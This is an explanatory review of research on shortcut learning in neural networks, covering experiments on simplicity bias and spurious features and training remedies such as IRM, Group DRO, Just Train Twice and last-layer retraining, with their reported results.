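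In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images of simple figures that varied in colour, shape, size and orientation. In the training set, all four properties changed together, so any one of them was enough to determine which of three labels was correct. At test time, the researchers combined the properties freely and checked which one the network's answers followed. A network that follows colour alone scores 100% when colour defines the correct label and 33.3% when any other property does.

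A fully connected network and a vision transformer (a newer architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches) produced almost exactly these scores. A 20-layer convolutional network also relied most on colour, but it made some use of the other properties. When the researchers excluded colour, networks relied on size instead.

To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest network that could fit each property's labels to within 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. None of the networks they tried could fit orientation, so it would need more than 273,000. This ranking matches the order in which the convolutional network used the properties. The explanation is not fully independent, because the researchers measured complexity with the same type of network, and a property that happens to suit convolutional networks would come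 out as both simple and preferred.

The number of cuts or weights that a feature requires is only part of what makes it easy to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term availability for everything that makes a network use a feature more than its predictivity would justify. They generated data from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut, and multiplied the shortcut's number by a constant before adding both into an input of 100 values. Multiplying a feature by a constant such as 64 changes neither the information it carries nor the number of straight pieces that the boundary needs, so the two features were equally simple by the definition of Shah and colleagues.

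The best possible classifier here combines both features, so some reliance on the shortcut was justified. The researchers calculated how much this classifier uses each feature and defined shortcut bias as how much more the network relies on the shortcut than this classifier does. When both features agreed with the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the other feature.

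In one set of tests, the shortcut had a predictivity of 85% and an amplification of 64. Given the correlation the researchers built into the features, the best classifier would be right about 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the core feature alone, so using the shortcut could improve accuracy only slightly. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Networks with a nonlinear activation function also had a larger bias than purely linear ones, which came close to the best classifier.

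In images, a feature can be more available because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions, and the colour of each gave evidence about the label. A standard 18-layer convolutional network relied more on the larger figure. When the difference in size was large enough, it did so even if the larger figure's colour was less predictive. They suggest that this may be why networks use backgrounds, which usually take up more of a photograph than the object does.

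Researchers can easily separate predictivity from availability in data they generate themselves, but this is harder when they measure availability in a network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability increased with its correlation to the label, so a high measured availability may partly reflect a strong bias in the data. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, which set availability through the input and not through the network's response. The paper also reports that in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, the large share of landbirds acted as another shortcut, and that the measure can miss a shortcut the network learns later than others.

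### Equal scores, different rules

If one feature is much easier to learn than the rest, every network should learn to rely on it, but if several are about equally easy, the choice can depend on chance. Shah and colleagues observed both cases when they combined the predictions of separately trained networks. In a dataset made up only of five-slab features, different networks relied on different features. Each was trained on few examples and scored about 75%, but combining ten of them improved accuracy by about 20%. In a dataset of seven-slab features and a linear feature that was uninformative in half of the examples, every network relied on the linear feature and made the same mistakes, so combining ten still gave 75% accuracy.

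In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) study the role of chance in practical systems. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different classifiers that do equally well on an i.i.d. test. To detect this, they train a system several times, changing only something arbitrary such as the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. They then run stress tests on the resulting classifiers to check behaviour that the i.i.d. test doesn't cover. A stress test may compare performance across subgroups, change the data in a specific way, or alter one detail of an input to see whether the answer changes.

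Underspecification shows up when classifiers score about the same on the i.i.d. test but differently on the stress tests. If they all did equally badly on the stress tests, the data could be at fault. D'Amour and colleagues report evidence of underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. The hundred BERT runs described earlier show the same pattern.

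They contrast this with a structural conflict, in which using the shortcut gives the best score on the training distribution. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the image doesn't show, so a classifier that ignored the ink would have done worse on the i.i.d. test. With underspecification, removing the shortcut need not lower i.i.d. accuracy, because a classifier that follows the intended rule scores just as well, as with the stars and moons.

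In the seven-slab experiment, the networks didn't use the harder features even though these would have given a better score, so it fits neither description. An engineer who removes a shortcut may therefore see the i.i.d. score fall, stay the same or rise.

### Is the preference total?

Shah and colleagues call their networks' simplicity bias extreme because the networks did not use the complex features at all. Most of the other controlled experiments found a partial preference for simple features. Hermann and Lampinen's network used the hard feature when the easy one was weak enough, and Scimeca and colleagues' convolutional network used colour together with the other properties.

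Scimeca and colleagues also ran their test on photographs of faces, in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label. Networks relied most on ethnicity and least on age, but no property dominated. The networks were perfectly accurate on new images with the training bias, which the three properties together couldn't explain, so they probably also used a cue that nobody had labelled. Real faces contain many features of similar difficulty, which may be why the preference was weaker.

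Even in the slab data, the result depends on the network's starting weights. Shah and colleagues first trained a network on slab features alone, then on data that also contained a linear feature. The network began to use the linear feature but still relied partly on the slabs. When they instead started the second stage from a mix of pretrained and random weights that was at least half random, the network ended up relying on the linear feature alone. Pretraining can therefore weaken the bias toward simple features if the earlier task required the complex one.

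In a doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tested a different change to training on the same stacked digits and photographs. The method trains a small four-layer network many times. After each round, Yunis finds and stores the few input directions that each layer's weights amplify most, typically three per layer. The next round starts from fresh weights, and training removes any part of the weights and their updates that lies along the stored directions. The new network therefore can't reuse the strongest features of the earlier ones, and nobody has to specify which half of the image is the shortcut.

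Yunis tested which half of the image the network relied on by replacing either the digit or the photograph with one from the other class. In the first round, swapping the digits made nearly every answer wrong, and swapping the photographs had no effect. In late rounds, swapping the digits made little difference, while swapping the photographs produced errors on more than 70% of images, compared with 50% for guessing. A network can therefore come to rely on the photograph, the harder half, even when both halves predict the class perfectly. Muon, a recent optimiser that gives more weight to minor directions in the updates, did not produce this shift by itself.

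The first round reproduces the original finding about ordinary training. The later rounds support the idea of a fixed order of preference, because networks used finer and finer details of the digits and switched to the photographs only when the blocked directions had removed most of the digit signal. The networks also became less accurate on ordinary new images, because the photographs are harder to classify. The method therefore shifted the networks' dependence from the digits to the photographs and did not lead them to use both.

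The method also did not carry over well to larger image networks. Yunis combined networks from successive rounds and tested their features on a related task with different data. The combination scored 30.4%, against 29.8% for a combination of ordinarily trained networks with different random starts. Yunis suspects that the larger networks relearned much the same features in a rearranged form that the method didn't block.

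In natural sound, a cue can predict the label perfectly in training without becoming a shortcut. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, chose five target sounds that often occur with another sound, such as applause with laughter. For each pair, they trained two networks to distinguish the target from four other classes. The first network's target clips contained the accompanying sound, and the second network's did not. The other four classes never contained the accompanying sound, so its presence identified the target perfectly in the first network's training data.

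Each score below is the average of the share of target clips that a network recognised and the share of other clips that it correctly rejected. Guessing gives a score of about 0.5. A network that detects only the accompanying sound also scores about 0.5 when the clips no longer contain that sound.

| Target and accompanying sound | Trained without it, tested without | Trained without it, tested with | Trained with it, tested with | Trained with it, tested without |
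|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.899 | 0.801 | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Dog, clock | 0.856 | 0.821 | 0.791 | 0.797 |
| Bird, wind | 0.762 | 0.845 | 0.889 | 0.713 |
| Car, male speech | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.767 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.847 | 0.579 |

Four of the networks trained with the accompanying sound scored significantly worse when tested without it. The largest drop was for liquid, from 0.847 to 0.579. Only the target clips differed between the two tests, and they account for half of the score, so the share of liquid clips that the network recognised fell by about 54 percentage points. For applause, the same calculation gives a fall of only 15 points. The networks therefore relied on the accompanying sound to very different degrees, although it was a perfect predictor in every pair.

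Part of these differences may come from the clips themselves. The bird network trained without wind also scored higher on clips with wind (0.845) than on clips without it (0.762), so nearly half of the drop for birds may not come from a shortcut. But the applause network trained without laughter did better on clips without laughter, so the small drop for applause probably understates how much the network trained with laughter relied on it.

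The dog network did no worse without the clock (0.797) than with it (0.791). The test had only about 50 clips of each class, too few to rule out a slight reliance on the clock, but heavy reliance would have caused a drop like the one for liquid. A perfect correlation in the training data is therefore not enough to produce a shortcut.

Bolaños and colleagues don't explain the exception. They trained small classifiers on top of a pretrained audio model with fixed weights, so a shortcut could form only from sounds that model already represented. The ticking may have been too faint, or barking may have been the more available feature. Training a network to detect the clock in the same clips would help decide between these explanations, as training on the slabs alone did for Shah and colleagues.

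## Training methods meant to prevent shortcuts, 2019 to 2022

From 2019, several research groups replaced the average loss that ordinary training minimises with objectives that penalise reliance on a spurious feature. Images and labels alone are not enough to identify which feature is spurious, so all of these methods need further information or an assumption. Some use a record of where each example came from, others use a label for the spurious feature, and the least demanding assume only that networks learn shortcuts first.

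### Several training environments

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues argued in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) that pooling and shuffling data before training, as engineers usually do, throws away useful information. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and grass differs between the two collections ("environments" in the paper), but the link between the animal's shape and the label stays the same. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment.

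Finding the best classifier for each environment inside a larger search is expensive, so the researchers also gave a practical version. It multiplies the network's raw output score Φ(x) by a number w, fixed at 1, and minimises

sum over environments e of [loss in e + λ × (slope of the loss in e as w changes, at w = 1)²].

Raising w makes all the network's answers more confident, and lowering it makes them less so. If either change would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope of the loss there isn't zero, and training adds a penalty weighted by λ.

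Suppose a network uses only a colour shortcut, with a score of +c for one colour and −c for the other, and colour agrees with the label in a share p of the examples. With the usual two-class loss, the slope is c × (s − p), where s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜ) is the probability the network assigns to its own answer. If p is 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, s can't equal both, so the penalty disappears only when the network ignores colour (c = 0). For a feature with the same p in every environment, the penalty is zero once s = p.

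Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization on a two-colour version of Coloured MNIST. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. They chose each image's colour from the flipped label, so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. A model that identifies every digit correctly scores only 75%, because a quarter of the labels are wrong.

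| Rule or network | Training environments | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Digit only (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The first two rows show why ordinary training gives a test accuracy so far below 50%. If the training environments are the same size, colour is right 85% of the time and the digit 75%, so colour is the better guess when they disagree. The best classifier for the pooled data therefore always follows colour, and the digit affects only its confidence. This classifier is right 10% of the time in the test. The trained network came close to that, and it must also have memorised some of the training images, since its training accuracy exceeded 85%.

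This is the kind of structural conflict that D'Amour and colleagues described, so the failure doesn't depend on simplicity bias. IRM succeeded because it could use the difference between 80% and 90%, which is lost when the data are pooled. Applying the earlier calculation to the drop between the two tests, the IRM network relied on colour for about 5% of images (3.9/75) and the ordinary network for about 94%. The 94% is slightly too high because memorised images inflate the training accuracy. IRM still scored six points below the network trained on images without colour.

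It is less clear when the method works on other data. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear models, but it requires at least d − r + d/r training environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent directions that the learned features keep. With 100 inputs and r = 10, that is 100 environments. They had no such proof for nonlinear networks, although two environments were enough in their experiment with digits. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that in the nonlinear case the method can fail badly unless the test data resemble the training data, even though it was meant to handle test data that differ.

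IRM can also fail when Coloured MNIST is changed slightly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports variants in which the practical version of IRM fails, more visibly when colour is the stable feature and the digit the unstable one. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), each label had two colours, and the researchers ran the original IRM code with two environments that mixed these colours 60:40 and 40:60. They also tried four environments with one fixed colour per label. IRM did no better than ordinary training in either case, while a greyscale baseline worked perfectly. If the two labels shared no colours, this result is unsurprising, because colour identified the label equally well in every environment and so counted as invariant.

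### Group labels

Minimising the loss in the worse of the two environments would not have helped on Coloured MNIST, since colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both. Minimising the worst loss can help if the data are divided more finely, so that at least one group contains only examples on which the shortcut fails. This requires someone to label the spurious feature as well as the class, so that each combination of the two, such as waterbirds on land, forms a group.

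Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a method called group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which minimises

the largest, over all groups g, of the average loss in g.

A network that relies on the background has a high loss on waterbirds on land, and under this objective a low loss on other groups can't offset it. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it draws an example, raises the weight of the example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and updates the network in proportion to the group's weight. Groups that the network handles badly gain influence as training proceeds. The network never receives the group label as an input, so it doesn't need one at test time.

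For their main test, they built Waterbirds, the dataset behind the first section's running example. They cut birds out of an existing photo collection and pasted them onto pictures of water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds were on water and 95% of landbirds were on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, half of each kind of bird was on water and half on land. The average accuracies below weight the groups by their share of the training set, so they correspond to an i.i.d. test.

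They also trained networks to recognise hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which most blond people are women, and used the MultiNLI sentence pairs, in which words such as "never" indicate contradiction. All the networks started from pretrained weights.

| Dataset | Training | Average, ERM | Average, Group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
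| Waterbirds | Standard, 300 passes | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | One pass | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard, 50 passes | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong weight penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | One pass | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard, 20 passes | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
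| MultiNLI | Three passes | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Under standard training, Group DRO helped little on two of the three datasets. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example in every group, so both the largest group loss and the average loss were almost zero. A network that does well on one objective then also does well on the other, even if it has merely memorised the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues write that networks trained with either objective did about equally badly at this point, which is true of CelebA and MultiNLI, but Group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds.

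The gains became large and consistent when the researchers used regularisation, meaning anything that stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. They penalised large weights far more heavily than usual or stopped training early, though only early stopping helped the language model. Because a regularised network can't fit every example, ERM fitted the smallest group poorly. After one pass through the training data, it classified only 7.1% of even the *training* images in the worst Waterbirds group correctly. Group DRO fitted the smallest group better, with slightly lower average accuracy.

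A small group is also easier to memorise. In the Group DRO network with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, with C a constant they tuned, so that training would give small groups more weight. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

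Much of the benefit comes from the group labels rather than the worst-case objective. When the researchers sampled every group equally often, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 63.7% to 88.0%, compared with 91.4% for Group DRO with the same tuning. On CelebA it rose from 47.8% to 83.3%, compared with 88.9% for Group DRO. But on MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training (64.8% compared with 66.4%), while Group DRO reached 77.7%. The researchers suggest that equal sampling overemphasised the rare group in MultiNLI at the expense of others.

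Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, give the exact weights that make a spurious feature v independent of the label y:

weight(y, v) = P(y) × P(v) / P(y, v).

With two equally common classes, two equally common backgrounds and a bias strength of 95%, each majority example gets a weight of 0.25/0.475, or about 0.53, and each minority example gets 0.25/0.025 = 10. A minority example then counts 19 times as much as a majority one. At 99.5% it counts 199 times as much, so the result depends heavily on which few minority examples the dataset happens to contain. To reduce this variability, Makar and colleagues also penalize differences between the network's internal features for the two values of v.

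Group labels can be useful without being exact. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, giving 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% for ERM with the same penalty on weights. Lipstick is closely tied to gender in these photographs, so this was a mild test.

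### Early errors in place of group labels

Someone still has to suspect the background and then label it in thousands of images. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tried to avoid this by studying how networks learn. They used the ten-class version of Coloured MNIST, at a bias strength of 99%. A network trained to recognise digits scored 50.3% when colour and digit were independent, against 96.4% for one trained on unbiased data. A network trained to recognise colours from the same biased images scored 99.97%, so the correlation with digits did not harm its accuracy. Similarly, in photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise, the corruption interfered with recognising the object, but the object hardly affected recognition of the corruption. This supports the earlier finding that a correlated feature becomes a shortcut mainly when it is easier to learn than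 the intended one.

When the spurious feature was easier to learn, the loss on majority examples fell quickly to near zero. The loss on minority examples rose at first and fell only after the network had fitted the majority. Examples that a network gets wrong early in training are therefore likely to be minority examples, so researchers can find them without knowing what the shortcut is.

Nam and colleagues train two networks side by side. The first is meant to follow the shortcut as closely as possible. Its loss is (1 − pᵠ)/q, where p is the probability that it gives to the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each example's influence by pᵠ. If q is 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its influence and one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%, so the network concentrates on what it already gets right. The second network uses the ordinary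 loss, with each example weighted by

(loss of the first network) / (loss of the first network + loss of the second).

The first network's loss is high on minority examples, and their weight is close to 1, while majority examples get a weight close to 0.

The table gives accuracy on tests in which the spurious feature is independent of the label. Guessing scores 10%.

| Bias strength | Digits, ERM | Digits, Learning from Failure | Digits, Group DRO | Photographs, ERM | Photographs, Learning from Failure | Photographs, Group DRO |
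|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% | 45.2% | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| 98% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 76.3% | 30.2% | 49.4% | 40.2% |
| 99% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% | 22.7% | 41.4% | 32.1% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% | 17.9% | 31.7% | 29.3% |

Surprisingly, the method beat Group DRO, which had the labels for colour and corruption. Nam and colleagues note, when discussing another dataset, that Group DRO optimizes for performance on the worst group rather than the average over groups, which may explain part of the difference. Networks trained on unbiased photographs reached 80%, so at a bias strength of 99.5% the method recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy. For digits it recovered a little under half.

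The method depends on the first network being thoroughly biased. When that network used the usual loss, the second one scored 49.9% on the digits at 99% bias, no better than ordinary training. A network trained with the usual loss also learns something about digits, so it stops failing on the minority examples that the second network needs.

On CelebA, hair-colour accuracy in the minority groups rose from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to Group DRO's 83.4%. Nam and colleagues also collected photographs of six actions in typical places, such as climbing on a rock wall, and tested on the same actions in other places. Accuracy rose from 51.9% to 63.0%, though the three runs with ordinary training differed by several points.

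*Just Train Twice* (2021) describes a simpler procedure with the same idea. An engineer trains one network in the ordinary way, with enough regularisation that it doesn't fit every example, and lists the training examples it gets wrong. The engineer then trains a second network from scratch, giving those examples more weight. As *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) puts it, the method treats the first network's mistakes as an inferred minority group. It uses group labels only for a small validation set, not for the training set.

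But an early mistake can have other causes. Nam and colleagues compare their finding with earlier work on wrong labels, which networks also fit late in training. Either method therefore treats a mislabelled landbird on land much like a waterbird on land, and gives it the same extra weight. And if the core feature is easier to learn, the early mistakes may provide little information about the spurious feature. Nam and colleagues state that their method assumes a shortcut that is easy to learn and some examples that contradict it.

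### When every example agrees with the shortcut

With the stars and moons, and in several of the controlled experiments, no training example contradicted the shortcut. P(y, v) is then zero for every minority group, so the formula for weights is undefined there. Makar and colleagues assume this case doesn't occur. Using other weights on the existing examples doesn't help either, because the shortcut and the intended rule both classify all of them correctly.

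The other objectives fail for the same reason. Group DRO minimizes the largest loss among the groups in the training data, and a network that uses a perfect shortcut has no loss in any of them. A shortcut that is equally reliable in every environment counts as invariant under IRM. Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice rely on examples that a biased network gets wrong, but when the shortcut is perfect, any remaining mistakes are unrelated to it. At a bias strength of 100%, something other than the training loss has to distinguish the shortcut from the intended rule.

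In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) train a set of models to fit the same labels using different parts of each image. They compare the models' input gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would alter a model's output, and penalize pairs of models whose gradients point the same way. For example, each image in Shah and colleagues' dataset stacks a digit and a photograph. If one model uses the digit, its gradient lies in that half of the image, and a second model can avoid the penalty by using the photograph.

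The penalty doesn't guarantee that the models differ in a useful way. Two models could respond to different strokes of the same digit, so their gradients would differ even though both still relied on the shortcut. Images with many easy features may also require many models before one uses the hard feature. Teney and colleagues later extended the method to need fewer models.

Two methods from 2022, DivDis (Lee and colleagues) and D-BAT (Pagliardini and colleagues), define the difference between models by their answers. They train models to agree on the labelled training images and disagree on other images, which need no labels. Some of these other images must combine features differently from the training images, such as a zero stacked on a truck. If they all have the training bias, forcing the models to disagree only makes one of the models wrong.

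Even with a perfectly diverse set of models, an engineer still has to choose one. Teney and colleagues state that generalising out of distribution requires information beyond i.i.d. examples, such as several environments, counterfactual examples or other side information. A small amount can be enough. Suppose there are two classes, two models disagree on some images from the new conditions, and the intended model is right on 90% of these images. If a person labels nine of them at random, the intended model will match more of the labels than its rival 99.9% of the time. Diversity thus replaces thousands of group labels with a handful of labels that a person must supply for images on which the models disagree.

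### Comparisons with well-tuned ordinary training

Many of the early gains were measured against ordinary training (ERM) with fixed or lightly tuned settings. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, ran a stricter comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They built DomainBed, a shared benchmark for methods that learn from several environments, and tuned every method with equal effort on seven datasets. Carefully tuned ERM did as well as the specialised methods. They argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings without access to the test environment.

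The original IRM paper partly anticipated these results. Arjovsky and colleagues expected ERM to do well when people assign labels by looking at the images, because the image then almost determines the label in every environment, and a single rule can be free of errors in all of them. They expected invariance to help more when the label comes from elsewhere, as when a network has to predict a biopsy result from an X-ray. Their Coloured MNIST resembles the second case because a quarter of its labels are wrong. The finding that ERM matches IRM on ordinary photographs doesn't refute their claim, but it removes most of the reason for using IRM on such photographs.

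Tuning matters just as much for methods that infer the groups. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, compared results for Just Train Twice with and without group labels in the validation set. When there were no group labels, they chose settings by accuracy on the worst class. CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, and CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays.

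| Dataset | ERM, tuned without group labels | Just Train Twice, tuned without group labels | Just Train Twice, tuned with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.2% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 48.3% | 81.1% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 51.0% | 69.3% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 65.1% | 72.6% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 60.4% | 60.4% |

These are worst-group accuracies. On the first four datasets, Just Train Twice lost most or all of its advantage over ordinary training when it had no validation labels. Part of the gap may have another cause. For those four datasets, the last column repeats earlier published results, while Gourabathina and colleagues ran the other experiments themselves and were promoting a rival method. On CheXpert, where they ran all the experiments, Just Train Twice gained 19 points even without group labels, although its average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 75.2%.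 The method can therefore work without any group labels, but an engineer without them can't easily check whether it worked.

A second spurious feature causes a different problem. Suppose the background in a car image and an object next to the car each agree with the label 95% of the time, independently of each other within each class. An engineer who knows only about the background balances the groups by label and background, so the background no longer carries information about the label. The object still agrees with the label 95% of the time in every group. A network that used to rely on both cues can now rely on the object alone and reach a worst-group accuracy of 95%, but its accuracy falls to 50% when the objects are random.

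Zhiheng Li and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, using car photographs that contained both kinds of cue. Methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut often increased it on the other. Gourabathina and colleagues proved a related but weaker result for Group DRO. Any population with at least two groups contains a group whose omission from the objective either leaves ordinary training as one of the best solutions or allows a solution that performs worse on that group than ordinary training does. They stress that this doesn't happen with every omitted group.

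Incomplete labels can still be very useful. In the same 2026 comparison, the researchers gave several methods only the race of CheXpert patients and measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of race and gender. Group DRO scored 69.6% and IRM 71.4%, compared with 41.7% for ordinary training, though their average accuracy was about eight points lower. The network's errors on race and gender may overlap enough that correcting for one helps with the other, much as lipstick could stand in for gender in CelebA.

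The older methods did poorly on medical records when they had no group labels. On a set of intensive care records, IRM had a worst-group accuracy of 64.7%, with large differences between runs. Learning from Failure scored 72.6%, compared with 72.1% for ordinary training. On a registry of heart patients, IRM and Learning from Failure both scored below ordinary training, and Just Train Twice fell from 93.3% to 67.2%. These groups differ mainly in how many patients they contain, so there may have been no strong shortcut to remove.

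Simpler changes can recover part of the benefit. According to *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, earlier work found that discarding examples from large classes, or sampling all classes equally often, can improve worst-group accuracy under otherwise ordinary training. Neither step uses group labels. The method of Gourabathina and colleagues takes an ordinarily trained network and corrects only its final scores, along the few internal directions where its errors concentrate. In their own tests, it reached 90.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without group labels, which suggests that ordinary training had already produced most of the features needed to recognise the birds.

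## Retraining the last layer: was the right feature learned after all? 2022 to 2026

Most of these methods change how the whole network trains, on the assumption that a network that relies on a shortcut hasn't learned good features for the intended task. In 2022 two groups of researchers found that ordinary training (ERM) often produces usable core features even when the network relies on a shortcut, and that much of the failure comes from how the last layer weights them.

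A typical classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which includes every layer except the last, turns an input into a list of numbers (2,048 of them in ResNet-50). The last layer is linear, meaning that it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. With two classes, it computes

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b,

where z₁ to z_d are the extractor's outputs, b is a constant, and the sign of the score determines the class. Suppose some outputs respond to the bird and others to the background. When bird and background conflict, the answer depends on the weights.

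Researchers decode a feature by training a new linear classifier on the frozen extractor's outputs, as in the earlier test for shape, texture and colour. If the new classifier does well on new inputs, the second-to-last layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can use, even if the original last layer did not use it.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) turned this measurement into a remedy they called Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). They train a network on the biased data in the ordinary way, then keep the feature extractor fixed and replace the last layer with one trained on a small set in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common.

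They drew the balanced set from the validation data, keeping all of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of every other group. They did this ten times and averaged the resulting weights. On Waterbirds this left only about 500 images for 2,048 features, so they also added a penalty on weight size that set many weights to exactly zero. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9%.

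| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, DFR | Average, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 88.9% |

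DFR roughly matched Group DRO, although it needs group labels only for the validation set. DFR has one advantage in this comparison, because it trains on validation examples that Group DRO uses only to choose its settings.

The new layer works best when it is trained on examples that the extractor has never seen. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced set from the training data instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments. The extractor has already fitted the minority examples in its training data, so its outputs for them differ from its outputs for new minority examples. A last layer trained on those outputs therefore works less well on new examples.

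Retraining more of the network lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA, from 88.3% when only the last layer was retrained to 83.0% for the last block of layers and 77.8% for the whole network from scratch. A few hundred balanced images are enough to reweight features the network has already learned, but too few to learn those features from scratch.

### Why the result changed minds

Retraining the last layer cannot recover information that the extractor has lost, so DFR's success implied that the extractor had kept the information needed for the task. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing Waterbirds networks on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained at a bias strength of 95% scored 73.8% on its worst group of ordinary test images and 93.7% with the backgrounds removed. A network trained at 100% scored 38.4% and 94%. A network trained on birds without any background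 scored 95.5%, so the biased networks had learned to recognise birds almost as well. The score they gave a whole image was close to the sum of their scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as if the last layer were adding separate contributions from each.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether Group DRO learns better features than ordinary training. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with Group DRO. After the researchers retrained the last layer of each network on balanced data, the ordinary network scored 91.1% and the Group DRO network 90.0%. Across six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, no specialised method kept an advantage of more than one or two points. Retraining didn't improve the best Group DRO networks, which suggests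 that their last layers were already nearly optimal.

Sagawa and colleagues had needed a strong penalty on weights to make Group DRO work. Izmailov and colleagues found that this kind of regularisation, too, mostly improves the last layer. On CelebA, ordinary networks trained with no penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy before last-layer retraining and the highest after it.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, reached a similar conclusion about domain generalisation, in which a network learns from several environments and then has to work in a new one. They trained networks on DomainBed datasets in the ordinary way, froze the feature extractors, and trained a new last layer on data that included examples from the test environment. This beat the best existing methods by about 10% to 15% and usually came close to training the whole network on all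 the environments. This fits the earlier finding that specialised methods do no better than well-tuned ERM on DomainBed, since a method that tries to improve the features has little to gain if they are already adequate.

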